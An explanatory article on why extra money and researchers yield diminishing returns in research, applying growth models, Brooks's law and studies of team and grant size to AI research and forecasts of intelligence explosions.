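# Diminishing returns to money and researchers in AI research

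## What does it mean for research to have diminishing returns?

Research has diminishing returns when each additional unit of money or labour produces less progress than the one before. Economists study this effect because new ideas drive long-run growth, and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now use the same equations to estimate how fast AI research could go. The effect also matters to funders. If a laboratory expects to reach a technical goal in ten years and a government doubles its budget for the whole period, the result might arrive in five years, in seven, or only a few months early. The outcome depends on why the extra money buys less, and the possible reasons are largely unrelated.

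### Four causes

A firm that doubles its land, workers and machines can at least double its output by doing everything twice. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the useful output. If two teams do the same work, they produce the same blueprint twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing to someone who already has the first.

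Duplicated work is the most familiar cause of diminishing returns. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call it "stepping on toes". Two researchers may independently find the same improvement in inkjet printing, and chip makers in a patent race knowingly repeat each other's work. Poor coordination also leads to duplication, since a large group avoids repetition only if its members know what the others are doing. Returns also diminish because some research consists of serial steps, each of which needs the result of an earlier one, so adding people cannot shorten it.

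Returns can also diminish because discoveries get harder to make, which would slow even a researcher working alone. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) compares a field to a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch may make the next one harder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples from AI of discoveries that can't be made again: developers have already removed duplicated text from the web pages they train models on, and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data.

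Finally, a programme may run short of something the new money does not buy. If a laboratory doubles its staff but keeps the same computers, some of the new researchers will have to wait to run their experiments.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list but groups duplication, poor parallelisation and rising difficulty under "diminishing returns". A funder has reason to treat them separately. Duplication and poor parallelisation are problems when a lot of work happens at once, so a programme can reduce both by spreading the work over more years. Rising difficulty depends on how much progress the field has already made, so taking longer doesn't reduce it. A shortage ends when someone supplies the missing input.

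### How money becomes research effort

Extra money can also raise salaries without paying for any more research. If every laboratory in a small field doubles its budget while the number of trained people stays the same, the laboratories bid against each other for those people and salaries rise. To the funder, this looks like a diminishing return, but there has been no increase in research effort, R, which combines all the people, experiments and computing power at work at a given time into one quantity.

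*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) shows how to separate growth in research effort (R) from growth in input prices. In AI research, the inputs are human researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems that help with the research. Total spending is the sum of each input's price times its quantity, so its growth rate is the growth rate of prices plus the growth rate of quantities, with each input weighted by its share of the budget. Only growth in quantities counts as growth in R. If a budget doubles and input prices rise by a quarter, research effort rises 1.6-fold.

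The weights rest on the assumption that laboratories minimize their costs, shifting money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of effort. Each input's share of the budget then equals its elasticity, the percentage by which effort rises when that input alone rises by 1%. The calculation also needs a price index, but Cunningham and colleagues find no existing one that suits AI research, because the price of computing falls quickly while wages do not.

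Measuring effort as a single number also hides differences between people. Tadepalli objects that it implies a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible, and his objection is a fair warning against measuring effort by counting researchers.

### The Jones model

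The standard way to put these ideas into an equation comes from the economist Charles Jones. In several growth models of the early 1990s, the growth rate of technology was proportional to the number of researchers, so a steadily growing research workforce would have made growth itself speed up. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this, and he changed the model to fit. In the notation now common in work on AI, it reads:

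dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology. In AI it usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power that developers need to train a model to a fixed level of performance. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises, and δ is a constant that makes the units on both sides match.

The parallelisation exponent, λ, measures how much research speeds up when more people work at once. Multiplying effort by m multiplies the speed of research by m to the power λ. Doubling effort therefore doubles the speed if λ is 1, makes research 1.41 times as fast if λ is 0.5, and has no effect on speed if λ is 0.

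The difficulty exponent, β, describes how past discoveries affect later ones. Earlier ideas help researchers find new ones, which economists call standing on shoulders, but they also use up the easiest discoveries. Jones writes the net effect as φ, which equals 1 − β. At β = 0, constant effort keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate, as the earlier models assumed. With β between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help, but too little to maintain the percentage rate, and above 1 even the absolute gains shrink. It follows from the equation that, at constant effort, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β = 1, a field that needed three years for one doubling needs six for the next and twelve for the one after.

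Most of the causes correspond to terms in this equation. Duplication pulls λ below 1, and β represents rising difficulty. A shortage of some other input limits R. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) makes this explicit by replacing R with a function that combines computing power and human labour. Higher wages and prices reduce the amount of R that a given budget buys.

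A constant λ describes serial steps less well. If λ is constant and above zero, enough effort can make research arbitrarily fast, which Trammell considers implausible. He thinks the tools available at the time limit how much effort a field can use at once. A value of λ that describes a doubling of effort may therefore be far too high for a thousandfold increase.

λ usually has an upper limit of 1, but Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the supplement to the paper by Chan and colleagues uses a central estimate of 1.40. Read literally, that means twice the effort makes research 2.6 times as fast, whereas it would only double the speed if no work were duplicated. The estimate belongs to a model of automated research in which the labour supply grows in step with the quality of AI software, so it is a doubtful guide to what happens when a funder hires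 twice as many people.

### When the result arrives

To get a date out of the model, one has to add up effort over time. Tadepalli does this by integrating the equation:

A(T)^β = A₀^β + βδ ∫ R^λ dt

A₀ is the level of technology today, A(T) is the level after a time T, and the integral runs from now until T. Reaching a given level of technology therefore requires a fixed total, summed over the years, of R^λ, which is research effort net of duplication. The two timeline results below are derived from this equation, and nobody has measured them directly.

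If a programme holds its effort constant, the integral is R^λ times T, so the time to the goal is proportional to R^(−λ). At λ = 0.5, doubling effort cuts the time to 71% of what it was, and a tenfold increase cuts it to 32%. The laboratory with a ten-year goal would finish in a little over seven years with double the effort, and in a little over three with ten times the effort. A larger β can lengthen the wait, but these percentages are the same however hard the field is.

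The total cost is effort multiplied by time, so it changes by the factor m^(1−λ). At λ = 0.5, the doubled programme costs 41% more in total, and the tenfold programme costs 3.2 times as much. The total stays the same only at λ = 1. Rising prices increase it further. If doubling the budget buys only 1.6 times the effort, as in the earlier example, reaching the goal takes 79% of the original time and costs 58% more.

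Most fields do not hold effort constant, however, and growth changes the answer a great deal. Suppose effort is already rising at a continuous rate g, and a funder permanently doubles it, so that it stays at twice whatever it would have been. The programme now has the effort it would otherwise have had one doubling time later. It stays ahead by that much and never by more, which means that a distant goal moves forward by at most ln 2/g, the doubling time of the inputs. The gain falls slightly short of this limit because the original programme would have used the intervening months to do some research too. Written out in full, if T is the wait without the extra money:

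time saved = −(1/λg) ln[2^(−λ) + (1 − 2^(−λ)) e^(−λgT)]

As T gets longer, the second term in the brackets approaches zero and λ cancels out. So for a distant goal in a fast-growing field, it hardly matters how much the extra researchers duplicate each other's work, as long as they get something done.

Research effort in AI is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. If research effort grows 2.5-fold a year, it doubles about every nine months, so a permanent doubling of effort can save at most about nine months. They also cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the stock of chips. If effort grew that fast, the limit would be about seven months.

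The table applies the model to a goal that is ten years away without extra money, at λ = 0.5.

| Growth of effort before the increase | Time saved by doubling effort | Time saved by a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 years | 6.8 years |
| 4% a year | 2.7 years | 6.6 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 9 months | 2.5 years |

In the stagnant field, the funder's money is the only source of additional effort, and it keeps speeding up progress until the goal is reached. In the fast-growing field, effort would have doubled anyway. Most of the research needed to reach the goal also happens late, when budgets are much larger. At 2.5-fold annual growth, about 60% of the accumulated research falls in the last two of the ten years. The table also assumes that the donation grows along with the field, so it overstates the effect of a fixed donation. A fixed yearly sum that doubles such a field's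 effort today would add less than 3% to it four years later.

A permanent doubling in the fast-growing field brings the goal forward by only nine months, but it also adds little to the cost. Assuming constant prices, total spending up to the goal rises by less than 1%, because the nine months avoided would have been the most expensive.

Jones reaches the same conclusion about whole economies. Moving a larger share of people into research permanently raises the level of technology but doesn't change the long-run growth rate, which in his model depends on how fast the population grows. Likewise, the doubled programme gains a lasting lead, but that lead doesn't keep growing.

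### Diminishing returns are not zero returns

Extra effort still speeds up research when returns diminish. At λ = 0.5, a programme with ten times the effort runs 3.2 times as fast, and whether that justifies the cost depends on how valuable it is to have the result early. With the same exponent, a field that lost nine tenths of its effort would run at about a third of its former speed. Chan and colleagues likewise expect that AI progress would slow dramatically if the field had a tenth as many researchers, though they offer no measurement to support this judgement.

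Whole economies may do too little research, even though some of it is duplicated. Jones and Williams had earlier found that the best level of spending on research and development was at least four times the actual level. That finding relied on estimates of the return to research, which they admit are hard to make, so in 1999 they checked it with a model that accounts for the losses from duplication. Private firms still spent too little in nearly every version of the model, mainly because an inventor collects only part of what an idea is worth to everyone else. The exceptions required both extremely strong duplication and a very high real interest rate. The result applies to an economy's research on average, and not necessarily to any particular programme.

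### Returns to research and scaling laws

In discussions of AI, "diminishing returns" often refers to scaling laws, which relate a single model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Scaling laws describe how much performance improves when a company makes a training run larger without changing its methods. The return to research is instead how much the methods themselves improve when more effort goes into improving them.

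Cunningham and colleagues separate scaling laws from the return to research by treating a model's capability as a function of algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. Scaling-law studies estimate how capability responds to training compute. The return to research, λ/β, is a separate term that describes how algorithmic efficiency responds to research effort. They give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the computing power needed to match it by a factor of about 700. A scaling law can describe what a developer would gain from 700 times as much compute with the methods of 2019, but not how many researchers and experiments it took to make the same gain through better methods.

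Larger training runs could therefore bring smaller and smaller improvements while research on methods continued to bring large ones, or the reverse. The two are not completely separate, though. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that methods have improved faster at the largest scale of training than at small scale, in which case efficiency and compute do not simply multiply.

The word "compute" is also ambiguous, because the same chips can train a model for release or test an idea. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training runs of released models. The other 90% was experimental compute, which belongs in R along with the researchers.

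## Why does doubling a research team not double its speed?

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, but not why some of that effort is lost. Within a single project, experienced people stop work to train newcomers, everyone spends time keeping colleagues informed, people unknowingly repeat each other's work, and some wait for results that nobody can speed up.

The best-known account of these losses is *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) by Fred Brooks, who had managed IBM's OS/360 operating system project. A man-month is the work one person does in a month, and Brooks objected to planning in that unit because it implies that people and months are interchangeable. He also claimed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which programmers now call Brooks's law.

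### Training newcomers

Brooks gives the example of three programmers who have four months to do a job that their manager estimated at twelve person-months. The first quarter takes them two months instead of one. If only that quarter was underestimated, nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager needs four and a half people and adds two. One of the original three spends the third month training the newcomers, which leaves two people making progress. At the end of that month, seven person-months of work remain, and five people can do only five of them before the deadline.

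Even if the larger team misses the deadline, it would still finish earlier than the original three, who would have taken five months on their own. Five people can do the remaining seven person-months of work in 1.4 months, so they would finish after 4.4 months. Brooks's conclusion that adding people makes the project later therefore depends on two other sources of extra work. Dividing the job into five parts instead of three wastes some finished work, and the team needs longer for testing. Together these would have to add more than three person-months for the project to take longer than five months.

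Brooks was sure that the larger team would do worse. Effectiviology's *Brooks’ Law* quotes his prediction of a "regenerative disaster" and a poorer product, but he leaves the reader to calculate these effects. He also called his law an "outrageous oversimplification", according to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*.

Time spent training new researchers matters less in a longer project. Suppose a laboratory doubles its staff, each newcomer needs a year to become productive, and during that year each takes up half of one experienced colleague's time. The laboratory loses half its output for a year. If the newcomers then work as well as everyone else, it recovers the loss in the next six months. Doubling the staff would therefore delay a project with less than eighteen months left, but the lost output would matter little in a ten-year programme. If the laboratory doubled every year, however, training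 would always take up half of its experienced researchers' time.

### Communication

Brooks also counted the pairs of people who might need to talk to each other. A team of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 10 people form 45 pairs and 50 people form 1,225. Doubling a large team roughly quadruples the number of pairs. *Brooks's Law*, an entry in the Jargon File glossary of programmers' slang, states that the expected gain from dividing work among N programmers grows in proportion to N, while the effort of coordinating and merging their work grows with the square of N.

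A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. If each person loses 1% of their working time to every colleague, the output of the team, measured in people working without interruption, is:

n(1 − 0.01(n−1))

| Team size | Pairs | Working time left per person | Output of the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 91% | 9.1 |
| 25 | 300 | 76% | 19.0 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 51% | 25.5 |
| 75 | 2,775 | 26% | 19.5 |
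| 100 | 4,950 | 1% | 1.0 |

If each colleague takes up 1% of a person's time, the fifty-first person has half of their time left for work and takes 1% from each of the other 50, so hiring them adds nothing to the team's output. Each hire after that reduces the output, and a team of 100 produces about as much as one person working alone.

No single value of λ describes such a team. Going from 10 people to 20 raises output by 78%, a λ of 0.83. Going from 25 to 50 raises it by 34%, a λ of 0.42, and beyond 50 people λ turns negative. The figure of 1% of a person's time per colleague is invented, but a smaller one would only move the peak to a larger team. If each colleague took up 0.1% of a person's time, output would peak at about 500 people.

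The usual reply is that few people in a well-run organisation need to talk to everyone else. Suppose the same 100 people work in ten groups of ten, and only the group leaders talk to people outside their own group. Ordinary members lose 9% of their time to their nine groupmates, and leaders lose another 9% to the nine other leaders. This cuts the number of pairs who talk from 4,950 to 495 and raises the organisation's output from that of one uninterrupted person to that of 90.

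Dividing a project among groups works only if each group can do its part without knowing much about the others. In software, a designer can often specify in advance what each component must accept and return. Researchers often find this harder, since they may not know which parts of a problem affect each other until they have solved some of them. A large staff is probably more useful once the researchers understand the problem well enough to divide it.

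### Tests on software projects

Records of open-source software can help test these ideas because they show who changed which line of code and when. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) analysed 201 projects from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The projects had between 2 and 1,711 contributors. The researchers divided each project's history into 42-week periods and measured output per person in eight ways, including the number of changes, lines of code and code complexity.

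Gote and colleagues estimate that doubling a team reduces average output per member by 22% to 30% if the pattern of collaboration stays the same. Total output would therefore rise by 40% to 56%, which corresponds to a λ between about 0.5 and 0.6.

These results support Brooks's explanation better than they support his law. Larger teams produced less per person but more in total, so on average the extra people did not slow their projects down. However, the study compares teams of different sizes and does not examine the situation Brooks had in mind, in which a manager adds people to a late project. It also measures output by the amount of code changed, and larger changes are not necessarily more useful.

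Other researchers have concluded the opposite. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues that the output of open-source teams can grow faster than their size. (Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, reported in 1913 that individual output falls as groups get larger.) According to *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), Murić and colleagues also found that output grew faster than team size in GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors.

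Gote and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the choice of data. Only about 1.4% of the more than 125 million repositories in the database they started from were original, collaborative software projects. The rest included personal projects, copies and even "clocks" that record a new change every second. They also show that ignoring how team members collaborate can make a larger team look more productive than it is. On two of their eight measures, output per person appeared to peak at a team size of 7 or 19, but this peak disappeared once they took collaboration into account.

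The same study contains some evidence for the modular reply. Developers in larger teams edited the code of more colleagues, but only up to a team size of about 50. Beyond that size, the number of colleagues whose code they edited stayed similar, so members of very large projects did not have to deal with everyone. Developers who made a larger share of their edits to other people's code produced less. Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in output per person, while team size and the two measures of collaboration together explained close to half. A project's organisation therefore seems to matter a great deal, although the data do not show how much a manager could gain by changing it.

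### Duplicated work

Researchers who never talk to each other save time, but they can't tell when they are doing the same work. Suppose a problem has 20 equally promising approaches and each researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers will try 8 different approaches on average, 20 will try about 13, and 40 will try about 17. Doubling the staff from 20 to 40 increases the number of approaches tried by only 36%. If the 20 researchers had agreed on a plan, they could have tried all 20 approaches.

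A manager who cuts communication to save time may lose some of that time to duplicated work. Splitting people into separate groups can have the same effect, since two groups may build the same tool without knowing it.

Real researchers probably duplicate each other's work more than the random example implies. They have read the same papers and had similar training, so they tend to prefer the same approaches. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If he is right, a programme may gain more by hiring people who disagree about what to try than by hiring more people who agree.

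Some repetition is useful, however, because a sound approach can fail through a mistake or a faulty instrument. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of failing this way, a second team trying the same approach raises the chance of at least one success from 50% to 75%. The second team adds 25 percentage points, half as much as the first.

### Serial steps

Better organisation can reduce the losses from training, communication and duplication. It can't remove a serial step. To find out whether a treatment prevents relapse for two years, a team has to wait two years, however many doctors it employs. A simple way to allow for such steps is to split the time to the goal into two parts:

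T = S + W·m^(−λ)

S is the number of years the serial steps take, W is the number of years the rest of the work would take at the present level of effort, and m is the factor by which the funder multiplies that effort. Extra effort shortens only the rest of the work, so the total time, T, can never fall below S.

The table assumes that λ is 0.5 and that the programme would need 20 years at its present size. It compares a version with no serial steps to one in which serial steps take 5 of those years.

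| Effort | Time with no serial steps | Time with 5 serial years |
|---|---|---|
| Present level | 20 years | 20 years |
| Twice | 14.1 years | 15.6 years |
| Ten times | 6.3 years | 9.7 years |
| A hundred times | 2.0 years | 6.5 years |

The serial steps add only a year and a half to the doubled programme, but they make the hundredfold programme more than three times as long. If the funder pays everyone throughout, the hundredfold programme with 5 serial years costs 32.5 times as much as the original, compared with 10 times without serial steps. Going from ten times the effort to a hundred times saves a little over three years and raises the total cost almost sevenfold.

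Computer scientists use a similar formula, Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If AI made 40% of the work 90 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about 1.65 times as fast. He calls the analysis simplistic. One reason for caution is that the serial share of a research programme can change.

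A team can sometimes avoid waiting by preparing for every possible result. Suppose a project consists of three experiments, each with ten possible outcomes, and the design of each experiment depends on everything the team has learned so far. Running them in order takes three experiments and three periods of time. To finish in one period, the team would have to run one version of the first experiment, ten of the second and a hundred of the third, or 111 in total. If the project had six such experiments, the team would have to run 111,111.

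Trammell uses an extreme version of this strategy, testing every possible model at once and keeping the best, to explain why unlimited computing power would not make AI research instantaneous. A model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1. Storing them all with present technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to use earlier results to decide what to try next.

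### Trammell's cap on usable effort

In the formula for T, the serial years stay the same whatever tools people have. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, proposed a more flexible limit in July 2026. He argues that the amount of research effort a field can use at once depends on its parallelisation technology, meaning the tools and organisation that let people divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, the supply of research effort or the parallelisation technology.

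His example is a factory that makes robots and wants to produce them faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at the same time, so the factory could make use of more engineers. Better robots might also let them rebuild the line much sooner. The limit therefore applies to engineers working with today's tools, but it isn't a permanent physical one.

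Trammell distinguishes two obstacles to speeding up AI research. First, each training run contains computations that must wait for earlier ones. Buying more chips lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each experiment. Second, researchers have to coordinate, and how many can work together productively depends on their tools. One of his examples of such a tool is software from the AI company Anthropic that coordinates teams of AI agents.

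Such a cap would make very large increases in spending much less effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field can use at most three times its present effort. At λ = 0.5, research would then go 1.7 times as fast whether spending rose tenfold or a hundredfold. If better tools raised the cap by 20% a year, the field would need more than six years before it could use the full tenfold increase. A funder could spend some of the money on simulators and faster instruments instead of more staff, but Trammell points out that raising the cap is itself a research problem, subject to the same constraints.

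How much the cap matters over time depends on how fast it rises. Trammell considers what would happen after AI systems had taken over research, when better technology would increase the number of AI researchers, who would then improve the technology further. He describes three cases:

- **The cap rises at least as fast as effective research effort.** It never holds research back, and the standard models remain correct.
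- **The cap rises faster than the technology itself but more slowly than research effort.** Progress still accelerates without limit, but it takes longer to do so.
- **The cap rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth.** Automation may raise the rate of growth, but growth does not keep accelerating.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the "generation time", which is the time it takes to complete one cycle of an AI system helping to build a better one. If the generation time stays fixed, capabilities can't rise to infinity within a finite period, no matter how large each improvement is. They could do so only if the generation time fell rapidly towards zero. Trammell and Ord both find that extra researchers can't make up for a step that takes a fixed amount of time.

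Standard growth models miss this limit because they hold λ constant, so going from 100 million researchers to 200 million helps as much as going from 100 to 200. Some work, such as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), uses past evidence to argue that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Trammell accepts that such evidence is informative, since his model would also rule out an explosion if the quality of algorithms had grown more slowly than the effort put into improving them. But faster growth in the past doesn't settle whether an explosion could happen, because he thinks parallelisation technology has usually kept up with the supply of researchers, in which case past data would contain few signs of a cap.

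The programme with 5 serial years shows how large the resulting error could be. Someone who saw only that doubling the effort cut the time from 20 years to 15.6 would infer a λ of about 0.36. They would then predict that a hundredfold increase in effort would cut the time to less than four years, but the formula gives 6.5.

Trammell does not measure how fast the cap rises, a question he says "has barely been studied". He also gives no data for his view that parallelisation technology has usually kept pace. He claims that forecasts need to take the cap into account, but not that it will necessarily delay an intelligence explosion. To measure this rise, researchers would have to separate the effect of many people working at once from the effect of rising difficulty, and he proposes doing this with different-sized groups of AI agents.

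The technical paper behind his report also suggests looking at past improvements to AI training methods. If the improvements work independently, different people could have discovered them at the same time. If they bring large gains only in combination, people probably had to discover them one after another, so a larger workforce would have saved less time.

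## Do larger teams, larger grants and crowded fields yield less per researcher?

Most of the evidence from science comes from comparing teams, laboratories and fields that already differ in size. These comparisons cover millions of papers, but they count papers and citations rather than measuring progress. Size is also rarely the only difference, since a group of fifty probably works on different problems from a group of three.

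### Team size and disruption

The best-known study of team size is *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017) by Wu, Wang and Evans, which covers 65 million papers, patents and software projects. *Nature* published it in 2019 under a similar title. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) summarises the study as finding that teams of three or fewer more often introduce new ideas, while larger teams more often develop existing ones. Small teams also tend to build on older and less popular work.

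Wu and colleagues used the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith had introduced in 2017. If a paper replaces earlier work, later authors should cite it without citing the papers it built on. If it extends earlier work, they should cite both. The index is:

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite at least one reference but not the paper. D runs from −1 to 1. Suppose 30 papers cite only the paper, 70 cite both, and 100 cite only the references. D is then (30 − 70)/200, or −0.2, so the paper counts as slightly "developmental".

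D describes the kind of contribution a paper makes, not how much it contributes per author. Ten people who extend an old idea together may achieve more or less than they would have on ten separate projects. Wu and colleagues found that large teams often develop what small teams discover. They argued that funders should support teams of many sizes, and did not conclude that large teams waste researchers' effort.

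The University of Utah's *Extramural News* (2018) describes an analysis by Michael Lauer, then a deputy director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in which papers with more authors attracted more citations. But a ten-author paper with twice as many citations as a two-author paper has only 40% as many per author. Citations per author can also be misleading, because people on large projects may spend only a small part of their time on each paper.

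Studies of research groups do not clearly show that larger groups are less productive. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, a review of this evidence, reports that groups seem to need about five to eight members and that there is no conclusive evidence that larger ones do better. A study of Norwegian microbiologists in the 1990s found no correlation between group size and productivity.

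### The dispute over the disruption index

*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) argues that the small-team advantage comes mostly from how the disruption index treats long reference lists. Larger teams cite more references. A longer list makes later papers that cite the original more likely to cite one of its references too, which raises N_B at the expense of N_F and lowers the score. It also raises N_R, the number of later papers that cite only the references, which pulls the score towards zero. In a sample of 47 million papers, average scores fell steeply until papers had about 30 references, then levelled off near zero. The same pattern appeared in randomly shuffled citation networks, which contain no real disruption.

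Huang and Xie then randomly deleted references from the papers of larger teams until their reference lists matched those of single authors. After this change, disruption rose with team size. They also designed a new index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. The average score on this index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index also ranks a random Nobel Prize-winning paper above a random ordinary one about 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the original index.

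Lingfei Wu, who co-wrote the original study, had already defended its result with Lin and Li in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025). They reported that the result holds after accounting for reference length, citation impact and historical period. They also warned that counting citations for only five years can make large teams look more disruptive, because the work of small teams may take a decade or more to have its full effect. Huang and Xie, however, found that the original index favoured small teams over every period they tried, from 2 to 30 years.

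Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) reply in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new index classifies developmental work as disruptive. One of their examples is a Nobel Prize-winning 1995 paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of very cold matter, from sodium atoms shortly after another group had made one from rubidium. The original index gives the sodium paper −0.55, which fits work that extended an earlier discovery, but the new index gives it +0.61.

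They trace the problem to references with few citations. If 100 papers cite a famous paper and only 40 cite one of its references, at most 40 can cite both, and at least 60 must cite only the famous paper. Its score against that reference can't fall below (60 − 40)/100, or +0.2. Most references have far fewer citations than a famous paper, so they raise its average score. Of 107 Nobel papers with negative scores on the original index, 106 had positive scores on the new one. So the new index's success at identifying prize-winning papers is weak evidence that it can tell disruption from development.

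The same authors also compared papers with equal numbers of references, using 9.4 million journal articles. Papers with several authors were more likely than single-author papers to be among the 5% with the lowest disruption scores, especially if they had ten or more authors. Large teams could still have a higher average score if their other papers scored high enough. The two sides also disagree about how the original index varies with reference length among papers with similar numbers of authors. Lin and colleagues found no consistent relationship, while Huang and Xie found a steep decline for every team size.

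Errors in the data add to the uncertainty. If a database contains none of a paper's references, N_B and N_R are both zero, and D takes its maximum value of 1 as soon as anyone cites the paper. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) warns that databases may contain many such records, and cites work by Holst and colleagues suggesting that these errors could substantially bias results. This also affects the claim by Park and colleagues (2023) that science has become less disruptive over time. If references are missing more often for older papers, the missing data account for part of the measured decline.

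Even if one side of the dispute is right, a funder's main question stays open. Huang and Xie stress that they did not estimate the effect of adding an author to a paper. Large teams may have better equipment or choose different topics, and splitting a team in half would change more than its size.

### Larger grants

Studies of grants are closer to a funder's problem because they relate output to money. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied 374 Canadian researchers with grants from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC). They compared each person's funding over four years with their papers and citations, and fitted the equation:

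I = a F^b

I is scientific impact, F is funding and a is a constant. The exponent b is an elasticity, so impact rises in proportion to funding if b is 1 and more slowly if b is lower. The table converts the estimates of b into the difference in output between a researcher and one with half as much funding.

| Measure of output | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
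| Papers | +32% | +79% | +31% |
| Total citations | +69% | +120% | +66% |
| Citations of the best paper | +48% | +73% | +49% |
| Number of highly cited papers | +16% | +16% | +35% |

Most of these figures are well below the 100% that proportional returns would give. The evidence is weaker for total citations, where none of the three exponents differed significantly from 1. In animal biology and chemistry, the number of papers also rose roughly in proportion to funding when Fortin and Currie left out the smallest grants. Funding explained at most 28% of the variation between researchers on any measure.

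Two small grants had an advantage over one large one because researchers differed so much, and funding two people gave a funder two chances of finding someone exceptional. The best paper of a researcher with twice the average funding attracted 58% more citations than the best paper of one average researcher. But it attracted 14% fewer citations than the best paper by either of two randomly chosen researchers who each had half as much money.

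In *Marginal Returns and Levels of Research Grant Support among Scientists*, Lauer, Roychowdhury and colleagues studied more than 71,000 scientists whom the NIH funded between 1996 and 2014. They compared each scientist's total grant support, measured with a points system, with three measures based on citations. Returns to further funding fell markedly once a scientist had the equivalent of about three R01 grants, the NIH's standard research project grant, according to R&D World's *NIH proposes grant cap that could help some labs and strain others*.

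Institutions show a similar pattern. Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018) quotes an analysis of institutions that received between $3 million and $440 million a year from the NIH. Per dollar, those with more funding produced fewer papers and had less citation impact.

Papers and citations may be poor measures of new ideas, so *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino, 2023) counted "emerging keywords". These are the subject terms in the PubMed database of medical research whose use grew fastest in a given year. The study covered 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine begun between 1991 and 2013. Recipients of larger grants used more emerging keywords in their papers, but the total rose in proportion to spending only for grants up to 5 million yen. For keywords that later became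 highly successful, output per researcher peaked at grants of about 50 million yen.

The study's design probably makes large grants look worse than they are. Ohniwa and colleagues counted only the papers of each grant's principal investigator, the scientist in charge, although large grants often support several other researchers. They left out those researchers' papers deliberately, arguing that including them could bias the assessment of larger grants. But the grant pays for those researchers too, so leaving out their papers understates what the money bought.

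### Average and marginal returns

A funder deciding where to spend the next dollar needs to know its marginal return, the extra output it would produce. A laboratory's total output divided by its total funding is the average return, which can be much higher. In Fortin and Currie's equation, the marginal return is b times the average. They estimated b at roughly 0.4 for papers in animal biology. If the equation described cause and effect, an extra dollar for the same researcher would produce only about 40% as many papers as the average dollar.

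The average can also make small grants look better than they are. Suppose a researcher would publish ten papers without a grant, 11 with a grant of 1 million yen and 20 with a grant of 10 million. Each grant produces one extra paper per million yen, but dividing total output by grant size gives 11 papers per million yen for the small grant and only two for the large one. The Japanese comparison of spending with total output has this weakness, because it counts everything the recipients published in the six years after a grant began, including work they would have done anyway.

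Comparing scientists who have different numbers of grants creates another problem. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, explains it in Calling Bullshit's *The NIH's "Rule of 21"* (2017), a criticism of an earlier NIH plan to limit grants. If reviewers are any good at their job, the scientists with the most grants are also better at using them. Giving two more grants to someone with one would not make them as productive as the average scientist who already has three.

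For example, suppose each of three scientists produces the same amount with every grant they receive:

| Scientist | Grants | Output per grant | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 24 |

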